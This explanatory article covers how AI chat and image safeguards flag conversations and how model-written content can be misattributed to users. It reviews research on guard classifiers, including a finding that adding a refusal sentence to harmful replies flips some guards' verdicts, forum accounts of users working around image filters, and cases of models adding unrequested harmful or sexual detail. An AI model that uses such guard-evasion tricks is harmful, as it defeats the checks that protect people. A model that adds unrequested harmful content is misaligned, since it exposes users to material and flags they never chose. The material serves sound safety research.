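# When an AI assistant's own words get its user flagged

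## What safeguards see when they read a conversation

AI chat services such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT automatically check conversations for dangerous content. These checks, called safeguards, are separate from the language model's own judgement. They can block a reply, log the event or count it towards a penalty on the user. The model writes much of the text they examine, so a safeguard may flag a passage that the user neither wrote nor wanted, and the flag is recorded on the user's account. The provider is the company that runs the model, a developer builds a product on the model, and the end user is the person who uses that product.

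Suppose a novelist asks an AI model for a tense thriller scene, set late at night in a university laboratory, in which a junior chemist realises that her supervisor has poisoned a colleague. She asks for short sentences and a sense of dread. Midway through the scene, the model has the supervisor explain how he made the poison, including the equipment, quantities and order of steps. The novelist didn't ask for this explanation, and it probably slows her scene down. A safeguard stops the text in the middle of the supervisor's speech, and she sees a notice that a safety check has interrupted the conversation.

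### The transcript and its authors

The safeguard had only a transcript to work from. A transcript consists of turns, which are single messages written by the user or the model, and the material around them.

| Part of the transcript | Who writes it | In the novelist's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The provider, the developer or both | A standing instruction to help with creative writing |
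| User messages | The end user | The request for a laboratory scene |
| Model replies | The model | The scene, including the supervisor's speech |
| Tool results | Websites, databases and programs that the model consults | A search result about laboratory work at night |
| Files | Whoever wrote the file | Her earlier chapters |
| Memory | Usually software that condenses earlier chats | A note that she writes thrillers |

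The novelist typed one row of this table and perhaps wrote the chapters in another, but the safeguards read much more than that. The Fable models are the most capable ones Anthropic offers to the general public. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks on them cover everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files, so content the user never typed can trigger a block. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says the company scans "prompts, completions, uploads" (completions are the model's replies).

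Each message carries a role label, which often shows who wrote it, but not always. Developers reach Claude through the Messages API, an interface that labels every message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant (the model). Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and gives an example in which the developer has written one by hand. Users also copy text from one chatbot and paste it into a message to another, which puts machine-written words under the "user" label.

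The model also keeps no memory between calls. Anthropic explains that, by default, the developer's software must resend the whole conversation with every request, including the model's own earlier replies. Chat apps do the equivalent out of the user's sight. Suppose no safeguard had fired and the novelist had answered the scene with "shorten the dialogue". The model would have received those words along with the system instructions, her original request and the entire scene, including the supervisor's speech. The scene, which was output one turn earlier, would now be input, so a filter on incoming material would check the poison passage even though her new message didn't mention poison.

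Anthropic is testing an exception called message threads, in which it stores the conversation for a short time and the developer sends only the new messages. The model still needs the earlier text to answer.

### Four points at which a check can run

The earliest check is an input filter, which runs before the model writes anything. The filter is a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories, often itself a language model) that judges what goes into the model. If it finds a problem, the provider can decline to run the request. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes prompt filters of this kind. The provider can also let the request through and steer the answer. For example, when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt on the spot, as its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes. The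 transcript then includes text added by the safeguard, which the user may never see.

A third possibility is fallback, in which a different and usually less capable model answers the blocked request. When the Fable safeguards block a biology request in Anthropic's apps, the request goes to Opus 5 by default, and the app shows which model answered. Anthropic lists toxicology among the covered topics and calls these safeguards "intentionally broad". The novelist's opening request contains no chemistry, so an input filter would probably pass it, though the word "poisoned" could trigger a broad filter.

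Chat services usually stream a reply, showing each piece of text as the model produces it. An output filter, which judges what the model writes, can check the text as it streams and cut it off, as happened to the novelist. On Anthropic's API the stream then ends with the stop reason "refusal" and, in most cases, the name of a policy area. The word is a little misleading, because the novelist's model had declined nothing and was still writing the supervisor's speech when the filter, a separate program, stopped the reply. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this kind of stop from a refusal that the model writes itself, which arrives as ordinary text.

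Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard partial output, such as a half-finished scene. But if a developer has set up fallback on Anthropic's servers and the reply is streaming, the second model receives the partial text and continues from it. A single assistant turn can therefore contain text from two models, with the policy problem in the part the first model wrote.

OpenAI has a gentler version of the mid-stream check for higher-risk uses. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that monitor the numerical patterns inside the model during generation for signs that harmful content may be coming. If they find any, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content. If the content is harmless, the stream resumes. Otherwise, the system blocks it. If the novelist had been using this system, she might have seen her scene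 pause for a moment and then continue, with no sign of why.

A safeguard can also check a reply after it is complete. GPT-6 Astra has a two-tier system that does this in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fast classifier detects content on those topics, then a slower reasoning model classifies the generated response against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a similar system that runs several times within each turn, on the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final output. An exchange classifier instead judges the prompt and reply together and gives one verdict for both, so the verdict does not show which of the two contained the problem.

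Checking a finished reply comes too late if the user has already read it, so the provider has to hold the text back until the check is done. In its developer documentation, OpenAI describes doing this for users it suspects of breaking policy. It delays the stream until the check is complete and shows no text if the reply fails. If the text is already on the screen, OpenAI may still prevent the user from sharing the chat.

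The last opportunity comes later, in stored conversations. For its Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic by default keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days, and automated systems assess them during that time, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a sophisticated attacker can spread a task over many sessions and accounts so that no single exchange looks alarming. To review at this scale, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions involving computer use and potentially harmful cyber use, then analyses the summaries for concerns about an account. Summarizing could obscure whether the user or the assistant wrote something. If a similar tool condensed the novelist's chat to "user obtained steps for preparing a poison", the summary would be true but would omit that she never asked for them.

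When OpenAI's systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff also assess it in context and can dismiss the flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says they do this because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". This review happens after the scene is written and can't undo it, but it can add to a log and lead to account enforcement, which ranges from warnings to bans.

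### Flags, thresholds and wrong flags

A flag is a safeguard's record that some text crossed its threshold. It is not itself a penalty, and a check may not result in a flag. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation. Still, a flag can have consequences before anyone considers a penalty. On its consumer plans, Anthropic ordinarily removes a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if its automated systems have flagged the chat as a violation, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

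The threshold is the score at which text gets flagged. Suppose a classifier rates text from 0 to 1 and gives the supervisor's speech 0.7. The novelist is flagged if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.8. The provider chooses the threshold and can set it differently for different users. Anthropic may temporarily raise the sensitivity of its detection models for users who repeatedly break its policies, so the same paragraph could pass on one account and be flagged on another.

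A low threshold catches more dangerous text but also more harmless text. A flag on text that does not break the policy is a false positive. On a test set of deliberately difficult biology conversations, the reasoning monitor that OpenAI used for GPT-5 had a recall of 0.838, meaning that it caught about 84% of the content it should have caught. Its precision was 0.647, so about 35 of every 100 flags were wrong. OpenAI had deliberately favoured recall and acknowledged that the system would sometimes block safe uses. These figures date from 2025 and do not carry over to everyday traffic, which has a quite different mix of harmless and harmful conversations. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still warned that the safeguards might occasionally stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

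Figures like these cannot show another kind of wrong flag, the misattributed flag, in which the text does break the policy but the person held responsible neither wrote it nor asked for it. OpenAI tested whether the monitor could tell dangerous biological content from other biology conversations. If the supervisor's speech were dangerous, any test of that type would count a flag on it as a success, whoever had introduced the speech. A provider could therefore eliminate false positives and still hold the novelist responsible for the model's embellishment.

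### Harm, authorship and cause

Whether the flag on the novelist's account is fair depends on three separate questions: whether the text is harmful, who wrote it, and who caused it to be written.

Whether the supervisor's speech is harmful depends on what it would enable a reader to do. A chemist might find that its plausible terms lead nowhere, in which case the flag is a false positive and no one is to blame. If the steps work, the fictional frame would matter little, because a reader could still follow them. Most of the safeguards described above exist to assess this kind of harm, and for that purpose it is reasonable to examine the text without asking where it came from.

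The model wrote the speech, and a provider that generated it on its own servers can in principle confirm this from its records. But a safeguard may not be able to tell who wrote the speech, because it may receive only the transcript, with role labels that a developer can fill in by hand, or a summary with no labels.

Cause is harder to determine, because a person can cause a text without writing it. The novelist caused the whole scene in the sense that it wouldn't exist without her request, but if that were enough for blame, every user would be responsible for everything a model writes. It is more useful to ask whether anything she wrote requested the detail or made it likely. If she had added "make the chemistry real enough to follow", the model could have written exactly the same speech, but she would have caused the detail in a sense that matters. The developer of her writing app may also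 have instructed the model to make all fiction technically accurate, or a search result may have supplied the procedure. Or the model may simply tend to add such detail unprompted.

OpenAI lets developers attach a safety identifier to their traffic, so that it can direct enforcement at one end user instead of the whole application. The identifier helps establish whose session contained the speech, but not whether the person in that session asked for it. This hardly matters when deciding whether to block the speech, because if the steps would work, blocking them is justified even though the novelist did nothing wrong. But deciding whether to count the speech against her account requires knowing whether she caused it.

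## How often the model's reply is riskier than the request

To measure how often models add dangerous material that nobody requested, someone has to rate requests and replies separately and compare the ratings. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) did this at Microsoft for 1,250 prompts and their replies.

Trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover four categories of harm (sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity (safe, low, medium and high). The researchers sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, two older OpenAI models, with no system instructions and content filtering off. Annotators rated every prompt and every reply independently in all four categories. A text's overall severity is its highest rating in any category, and "harmful" means anything above safe, including some fairly mild material.

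The reply was less severe than the prompt in 61% of the pairs, equally severe in 36%, and more severe in 3.2%, or 40 pairs. About four fifths of the pairs with equal severity were safe replies to safe prompts. In one of the others, GPT-5.1 repeated the user's sentence about armour-piercing ammunition, adding only a comma. A filter that read only the reply would have attributed the user's mildly violent words to the model.

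By the paper's counts, 32 of the 40 replies that were more severe than their prompts followed prompts that the annotators had rated safe.

| | Safe reply | Harmful reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompt | 364 | 32 | 396 |
| Harmful prompt | 745 | 109 | 854 |
| Total | 1,109 | 141 | 1,250 |

About 13% of the harmful prompts got a harmful reply, as did 8% of the safe ones. The gap is surprisingly small, mainly because the models refused or softened most of the harmful requests, so a service can't rely on the prompt to decide which replies to check. If it checked only the replies to harmful prompts, it would read 854 of them, find 109 harmful ones and miss all 32 that followed safe prompts. That is a good reason to run an output filter, though the filter may flag a reply to a user who asked for nothing harmful.

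### Two ways a reply becomes more severe

Hu and colleagues read the 40 cases and found two mechanisms. In one, unsolicited elaboration, the model responds to a harmless or mildly harmful prompt by adding harmful detail that the user did not request. One prompt stated only that the thumbscrew is a torture instrument first used in early modern Europe. The model agreed and explained how the device crushed fingers and broke bones, which raised the violence rating from safe to medium. The novelist's poison speech would be another example.

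In compliance escalation, the prompt is already harmful and the model answers it at the same or a higher severity instead of refusing. This happened in eight of the 40 cases. In one, a user described an interest in bondage and listed some equipment. The model gave detailed advice on using each item, and the sexual rating rose from medium to high.

Neither example is obviously dangerous. An encyclopedia would describe a thumbscrew in much the same way, and the bondage advice was mostly about avoiding injury. The ratings reflect how explicit and detailed a text is, which is only loosely related to how much harm it could do. The researchers partly concede this about a second test, where some apparent elaborations were accurate historical or educational answers that the scoring rules counted as violence.

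Most of the rises were also mild. Of the 32 harmful replies to safe prompts, 29 reached only low severity, three reached medium and none reached high. All seven high-severity replies in the study followed harmful prompts. A provider that penalised accounts only for high-severity text would have penalised nobody in this sample who had sent a safe prompt. If it had penalised accounts for text of low severity or above, it could have penalised 32 such users.

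The categories also differ. When a prompt contained sexual content, the reply did too in 25% of cases, compared with 7% to 11% for the other three categories. But only 11 of the 58 sexual replies followed a prompt with no sexual content, whereas 14 of the 33 violent replies followed a prompt with no violence. These counts are too small for more than a rough comparison.

The study also leaves out much of what matters to the novelist. It has no category for chemistry, biology or hacking, and every conversation in it is a single English prompt with a single reply. Models might add more or less risk over a long conversation. The second test covered a wider range of models, putting 600 public prompts to six of them. The share of replies rated more severe than the prompt ranged from 3.5% for GPT-4.1 to 9.7% for Grok 4. However, an AI grader assigned those ratings, and it had done badly at rating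 replies when the researchers compared its ratings with people's.

### How AI graders do on replies

For that check, Hu and colleagues had two general-purpose models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, rate the same prompts and replies using Microsoft's published definitions of the four harms. They then compared the models' ratings with the human ratings.

| Grader | Text rated | Precision (share of flags that were right) | Recall (share of harmful content caught) |
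|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompts | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | Replies | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Prompts | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Replies | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Much of the fall in precision occurred because harmful content was far rarer in the replies, so mistakes made up more of the graders' flags. GPT-5 wrongly flagged safe ratings at nearly the same rate for both, about 4% on prompts and 5% on replies. If rarity had been the only difference, its precision would have dropped from 0.82 to about 0.40. The rest of the drop, to 0.23, came mostly from missing half the harmful content in replies. Adding worked examples from the study's own data to the graders' instructions didn't close the gap.

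The researchers also sorted GPT-5's 329 errors on replies by type, using two language models to code them and a third to settle disagreements. Educational, historical, fictional or similar framing accounted for 47% of the errors, producing 89 false positives and 63 misses. In another 43%, safe text contained a trigger word. Some of these words appeared in refusals or crisis support, so a model that names the violence while declining a violent request can have its refusal flagged.

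The length of replies may add to the difficulty of grading them. The median prompt was 95 characters long and the median reply about 1,000, so a reply has roughly ten times as much text in which an alarming word could appear. Providers generally use purpose-built classifiers, which may do better than a general-purpose model given a page of definitions.

### Who is behind 100 flagged replies

According to the human ratings, 109 of the 141 harmful replies (77%) followed a harmful prompt and 32 (23%) followed a safe one. If GPT-5 flags 100 replies, about 23 of the flags are right. Applying the 77% share to those 23 gives a rough estimate of 18 replies to users who asked for harm. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 30.

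| Of 100 flagged replies | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply to a harmful prompt | 18 | 30 |
| Harmful reply to a safe prompt | 5 | 9 |
| Safe reply (false positive) | 77 | 61 |

So 18 to 30 of every 100 flags would be correct and trace back to a harmful prompt. Another five to nine would be misattributed if the provider held the user responsible for them.

The false positives complicate this, because some of them also follow harmful prompts. When a grader wrongly flags a refusal, the flagged user may still have made a harmful request. In this sample, 745 of the 1,109 safe replies followed harmful prompts. If the graders' mistakes were spread evenly across the safe replies, about 70 of the 100 flagged replies would follow harmful prompts, whichever grader was used. That figure is high mainly because the annotators made two thirds of their prompts harmful. It would be far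 lower on a service where most requests are harmless.

The estimate combines figures that count different things. Precision refers to ratings in a single category, with four ratings per reply and 5,000 in all, while the 141 refers to whole replies. One reply can collect several wrong flags, so precision per reply could be higher or lower than the figures used here. The estimate also assumes that a grader catches harmful replies equally well whatever prompt came before, which may not be true because the harmful replies to safe prompts were mostly mild. Finally, some of the harmful prompts were insults or plain statements, including the sentence about ammunition, rather than requests for harm.

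Ordinary traffic would change the result more than any of this. If one prompt in ten had been harmful and the models had behaved the same way, about 85% of the harmful replies would have followed safe prompts. Precision would probably have fallen further too. But the annotators wrote even the safe prompts with the harm categories in mind, as the thumbscrew example shows, so requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets would presumably draw harmful replies much less often than 8% of the time. The 18 to 30 is best read as a reason not to treat a flagged reply as evidence about the user. A provider would need its own traffic data to estimate the actual figure.

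### When a language model rewrites an image request

Image services can add another step between what a person types and what a safeguard judges. The user describes a picture in a chat, a language model expands the description, and an image model draws from the expanded version. In OpenAI's image tool for developers, the language model "will automatically revise your prompt". OpenAI's example begins with a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt adds that both animals are cute and friendly, and adds a "warm, heartwarming style".

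Additions can be much longer. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes how its cloud service handled requests to DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image model that the service stopped offering in March 2026. The service expanded a six-word request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline into a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Customers could not switch off this rewriting, and the content filter ran after it, so the filter checked wording they had not chosen.

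In OpenAI's current system, policy checks can refuse a request before it reaches the image model, according to the company's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. A separate monitor then examines all text and images supplied to the image tool, and later the finished picture. The text presumably includes the revised prompt.

Suppose the novelist asks for a book cover showing a chemist alone in a laboratory at night. The language model adds a body on the floor and a spreading pool of blood, and the monitor blocks the description as violent. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, a developer's software would then receive an error, which can list the stage of the block as "input", "output" or, rarely, "unknown". Here it would be "input", because the monitor blocked the text rather than the picture. The label would be the same if the novelist had asked for the blood herself, because it only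 identifies where the check fired.

OpenAI nevertheless calls the error type "image_generation_user_error". The guide's sample code suggests that the user change the prompt, even when the check blocked the finished image. The sample error doesn't include the revised prompt, so the novelist might be trying to fix wording she has never seen.

Rewriting can also make a request safer. Microsoft's version for DALL-E 3 included guidance meant to steer prompts away from sexual, violent and other disallowed content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares an instant mode with a thinking mode, which reasons about the request before drawing. OpenAI tested both on prompts designed to produce images that break its rules. Before any blocking, 22.0% of the images generated in instant mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the lower rate to training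 the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones.

A smaller experiment in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers suspected that models which handle both text and images were making unsafe prompts worse by adding toxic detail. They had several models rephrase such prompts, scored the results with Perspective API, a tool that rates the toxicity of text, and concluded that their suspicion was probably wrong. This experiment and OpenAI's test both began with bad requests, so neither measured how often rewriting adds something objectionable to an innocent request, which is what matters for the novelist's book cover.

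The thinking-mode results also show that a user can intend harm and still write a prompt that passes the check, so a harmless-looking prompt isn't enough to clear them. OpenAI designed every prompt in the test to get a rule-breaking image, but the check on the prompt caught only 48% of the cases in which that mode produced one.

Some users report the opposite. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum called *Worried about being banned*, one person said the assistant responded to rejected image requests by proposing new wording. The user approved the suggestions, and the service sometimes rejected those too. The same person asked for a woman in a wool sweater and got one with bare shoulders, then admitted using that picture to get a male version that the filter had earlier refused. Another user, in *Ai censoring itself! no human available to fix!*, complained that ChatGPT had blocked its own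 output after being left to decide what to generate. These complaints are unverified and don't show how common the problem is, but they are consistent with how these tools work.

### Sexualised images that nobody asked for

Image models can add sexual content even when the prompt hasn't been rewritten. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, generated 5,984 images of people from descriptions of their appearance, such as a man with grey hair. They used two openly available image models, one trained on material meant to be safe for work. They report explicit content in 22% of the images, although the prompts weren't written to get around the models' safeguards. Prompts that mentioned features often considered unattractive, such as a wide nose, produced more sexualised images. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) also describes recurring exposed skin in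 generated images of women.

For some of the images, Dinkar and colleagues first had a language model expand the description, much as a commercial service might. But they gave that model an instruction intended to keep its safety training from interfering, so the 22% can't be used as an estimate for ChatGPT or similar products. OpenAI's published tests can't be used that way either, because they include only prompts designed to break the rules.

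When a service blocks a picture, the user may be unable to tell whether the image model or the filter was at fault. In a forum thread titled *API Issue*, a developer described asking gpt-image-2, an OpenAI image model, for a goth-themed aerobics show and writing "non-sexual" in the prompt. The service blocked the result as sexual at the output stage. The model may have drawn something sexual despite the instruction, or the filter may have misjudged a harmless picture of people in leotards. The developer couldn't check because the service returned only an error.

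In the best-known video case, Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, tried Grok Imagine, a video tool from Elon Musk's company xAI, in August 2025. She asked for Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella music festival and selected the "spicy" preset, which is meant to add provocative elements, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* (2025). The tool produced a video of Swift tearing off her clothes. Weatherbed wrote, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that she had not specifically asked for nudity. eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* describes a similar test by the trade publication Deadline, in which a prompt about Scarlett Johansson walking the red carpet led to a video of her lifting her dress to show her underwear.

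Weatherbed partly caused the video by choosing the "spicy" preset, which invites something suggestive. But xAI decided what the preset would do, and the model went as far as nudity. If a safeguard recorded only that her account had produced a nude video of a celebrity, a reviewer would need to see the prompt and the preset to judge how much of it she had requested.

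## How classifiers decide whose text is risky

A human reviewer can compare a flagged reply with the request that led to it and see who introduced the dangerous part. An automated safeguard can do this only if its designers had it rate the user's text and the model's text separately. The moderation tools available in the early 2020s didn't make this distinction. Companies had built those tools for online content such as comments, where each text usually has one author.

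### Two tasks for one guard model

Llama Guard is a guard model, a language model that labels messages as safe or unsafe under a written policy. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta argued that judging a user's messages and judging an AI model's messages are different tasks, because users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it. As far as they knew, nobody had separated the two tasks before.

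Llama Guard uses a single model to classify both the user's text and the AI's, and the wording of its instruction determines which it judges. The instruction names the role, either "User" or "Agent" (the AI model), and includes the forbidden categories, the conversation and the required answer format. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", lists the categories that the text violates. The probability it gives to the first word of its answer serves as a score, which a developer can compare with a threshold.

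In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI model suggests stealing one from a zoo. A classifier told to assess the user's messages should answer "safe", while one told to assess the model's should answer "unsafe", with criminal planning as the category. The user's question was slightly odd, but the theft was the model's idea, much as the poison procedure was in the novelist's scene.

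Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard's training data from opening prompts in a set of conversations collected by Anthropic. They had a Llama model write a mix of cooperative and refusing replies, and expert testers labelled each prompt and each reply. Of the 13,997 pairs, 6,769 had an unsafe prompt and 7,447 had an unsafe reply, so at least 678 pairs combined a safe prompt with an unsafe reply. The training data therefore included examples like the novelist's. The count doesn't show how often models normally give unsafe replies to safe prompts, because the researchers wanted cooperative replies.

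On the quarter of the data held back for testing, Llama Guard had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.86 for prompts, and 0.90 and 0.87 for replies. It did not have the trouble with replies that Hu and colleagues found in general-purpose graders. But about half the replies in this test were unsafe, which makes high precision easier, and the same testers had labelled both the training and test data under the same policy. Llama Guard did worse on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labelled under a different policy. Its AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1, was 0.945 on its own test prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat.

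Meta has since narrowed the instruction. Under the original template, reproduced in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the classifier had to assess the named role "in the above conversation". In a long chat, that could include every message from the role, so one harmful message from the model could cause its side to be rated unsafe for the rest of the conversation. Meta limited the assessment to the role's last message in Llama Guard 2 and kept that limit in Llama Guard 4.

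Meta also tells developers to leave out the model's reply when they check a user's message, but to include the user's message when they check the reply, because it provides context. This keeps the supervisor's speech from affecting how Llama Guard rates the novelist's request, though the wording of her request can still affect the rating of the speech.

### Separate ratings and reasons

Later guard models can rate both the user's prompt and the assistant's reply without two separate instructions. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version with two classification heads (small output layers on a shared model). One labels the prompt when it arrives, and the other labels each token (a word or part of a word) of the reply as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial.

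*ProGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that labels the user's query and the assistant's reply separately as safe or unsafe, but outputs only one risk category if either is unsafe. If a provider stored only the category, its record might list "violence" without showing whether the user or the assistant wrote the violent text.

In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe a guard that reads a whole conversation, including any images the user uploaded, and assesses the user and the assistant separately. For each, it returns a safety rating, the violated policy categories and a written reason, so a reviewer would know what to check. In the novelist's case, it might rate the user safe because she asked for suspense and no chemistry, and the assistant unsafe because it supplied a procedure.

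The reasons LLaVAShield gives for its ratings are meant for people to read and do little for accuracy. When Huang and colleagues removed them, the score for users fell by less than a point and the score for assistants rose by nearly two points. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the reasons in the training data, so LLaVAShield learned to produce plausible explanations, which may not reveal what led to its ratings.

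On 330 test conversations, LLaVAShield had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) of 95.7 for users and 92.2 for assistants. GPT-5-mini, the next best model, scored 75.5 and 77.9. LLaVAShield never rated a safe user unsafe in this test, which seems to be what the novelist needs.

The test hardly covers her situation, though. The researchers had an automated attacker pursue harmful goals against two AI models and kept 756 of the resulting unsafe conversations. They labelled every user in these conversations unsafe because the user was an attacker. They then added 2,000 harmless conversations and labelled both sides safe, so none of the original conversations pairs an innocent user with an unsafe assistant.

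The researchers also created variations on this data. In some, they rewrote the unsafe replies as safe ones, which taught the guard that an unsafe request can get a safe reply. In others, they removed a category from the policy and relabelled the affected side, user or assistant, as safe. That could occasionally have left the user labelled safe and the assistant unsafe, but only because the rules had changed, since the user was still an attacker.

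A guard could therefore score well on this test by assuming that an unsafe assistant must have an unsafe user. The published scores imply that the test contained 170 unsafe users and 129 unsafe assistants. If every unsafe assistant was talking to an unsafe user, as in the original data, a guard that rated assistants perfectly and applied this assumption would catch 76% of the unsafe users without flagging any safe ones. Its F1 score for users would be about 86, well above GPT-5-mini's. There is no evidence that LLaVAShield works this way, but the test can't rule it out. A guard that did would flag the novelist whenever it rated the assistant's reply unsafe.

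### How a prompt affects the verdict on its reply

Even with fair training data, a guard can't reliably judge a reply without seeing the question. Suppose the novelist asked whether the supervisor's mixture would really work and the model answered, "Yes, but he should use twice as much." On its own, that answer could be about a poison or a recipe. But when the guard also sees the question, an alarming question can make a harmless answer look worse.

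Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, call this prompt leakage. They use Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a label given some text to the probability of the text given the label. With logarithms, the odds that a conversation is unsafe split into a sum:

log-odds of "unsafe" = reply term + prompt term + constant

reply term = log p(reply | prompt, unsafe) − log p(reply | prompt, safe)

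prompt term = log p(prompt | unsafe) − log p(prompt | safe)

Here p(reply | prompt, unsafe) is the probability of the reply, given the prompt, if the correct label is "unsafe". The constant depends on how common unsafe conversations are and is zero if safe and unsafe ones are equally common.

Suppose a user asks for a poison recipe and the model refuses. The suspicious prompt might add a term of +3, and the refusal a reply term of −2. The sum is +1, or a 73% probability of "unsafe", even though the model did the right thing. The reply term alone gives 12%. The error could go the other way for the novelist. If her harmless request adds −3 and the poison speech adds +2, the sum is −1, or 27%, and her innocent wording would help a dangerous passage go unflagged.

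A conventional guard predicts the label from all the text at once, so it can mix the two terms. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard to use only the reply term when it judges a reply. It hides words of the reply and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the reply is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The assumption that gives the better reconstruction becomes the verdict. The prompt is available as context, but how suspicious it looks doesn't affect the score. Lek and colleagues report less leakage than in conventional guards. Some influence from the prompt may remain, because the probabilities are a trained model's estimates.

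Judging only the prompt would not solve the problem. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues sent 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models. A language model then labelled the 41,944 usable pairs of prompts and replies, and two people checked a sample. The prompts' existing labels matched the pairs' labels only 50.46% of the time, mostly because the models replied safely to prompts labelled malicious. Part of this gap is due to definitions, since many of those prompts were labelled malicious for trying to override a model's instructions, whether or not they requested anything dangerous.

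Whether a prompt drew a harmful reply also depended on the model. Of the 509 prompts that got a harmful reply from at least one of the seven models, 159 got one from only a single model, and only 18 got one from all seven. A person could send the same words to two services and be flagged on only one because the models respond differently.

Mishra and colleagues then trained five classifiers on the pairs. The best, based on Llama Guard 3, had an AUPRC of 0.885 when it was given the reply. Without the reply it scored 0.052, barely better than the 0.036 expected from guessing. The other four scored between 0.38 and 0.51 from the prompt alone and between 0.65 and 0.71 with the reply. All five were trained with replies present, so a classifier designed for prompts might do better on prompts alone. With only the first 30% of the reply, the classifiers reached roughly 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they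 had with the whole reply.

That early signal would be less useful for the novelist, whose scene turns dangerous only midway. The labels may not suit her case either. To label a pair, the language model had to decide whether the reply complied with a malicious intent. She had none, so on a strict reading the poison speech would count as safe. A label that appears to describe only the reply can thus depend on an assumption about the user. LLaVAShield's data was built on the assumption that users in unsafe conversations were guilty, whereas here a dangerous reply could be labeled safe because the user was innocent.

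### The refusal-cue shortcut

Training data can also tie a label to a style of writing. To train a guard to classify replies, researchers need both safe and harmful answers to bad requests. A convenient method is to have a cautious model refuse the requests and a more compliant model answer them. The safe examples then tend to contain apologies and refusals, and the guard may learn to treat that wording as evidence of safety.

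*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost no refusals are labelled harmful in two widely used datasets. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, and all 10,651 refusals among them are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". But a reply can apologise, decline and then provide the dangerous material anyway, and a classifier trained on either dataset would have seen few such replies or none.

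To test whether guards had learned the shortcut, the researchers added only a sentence of refusal to replies that people had labelled harmful. They counted how often a guard that had correctly judged the original harmful changed its verdict to unharmful. As a control, they added unrelated sentences, such as one stating that Paris is the capital of France. They tried three refusals and three controls on each reply and counted a failure if any of the three changed the verdict.

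The experiment covered nine guards from six families. These are the results for five of them on 282 harmful replies, with the added sentence at the start.

| Guard | Training data | Verdicts changed by a refusal | Verdicts changed by a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
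| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The percentages are shares of all 282 replies, including those a guard had missed from the start. WildGuard caught only 67.38% of the unmodified replies, so a refusal could reverse more than half of its correct classifications.

The two guards with little sensitivity to refusals were trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it. Aegis2's creators added 5,200 safe replies that offer alternatives, explain risks or change the subject as well as refusing. This is consistent with the data causing the shortcut but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in other ways. Feng and colleagues also found the shortcut in versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, but their developers haven't disclosed enough about the training data to check the explanation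 there.

Guards often stopped classifying an altered reply as harmful while still classifying it as complying with the request, so mistaking replies for refusals does not fully explain the changed verdicts. The researchers could test this because five of the nine guards also report whether a reply is a refusal. When an added sentence changed WildGuard's verdict on harm, it also changed its verdict on refusal about 62% of the time. For the larger Qwen3Guard model, the figure was about 19%.

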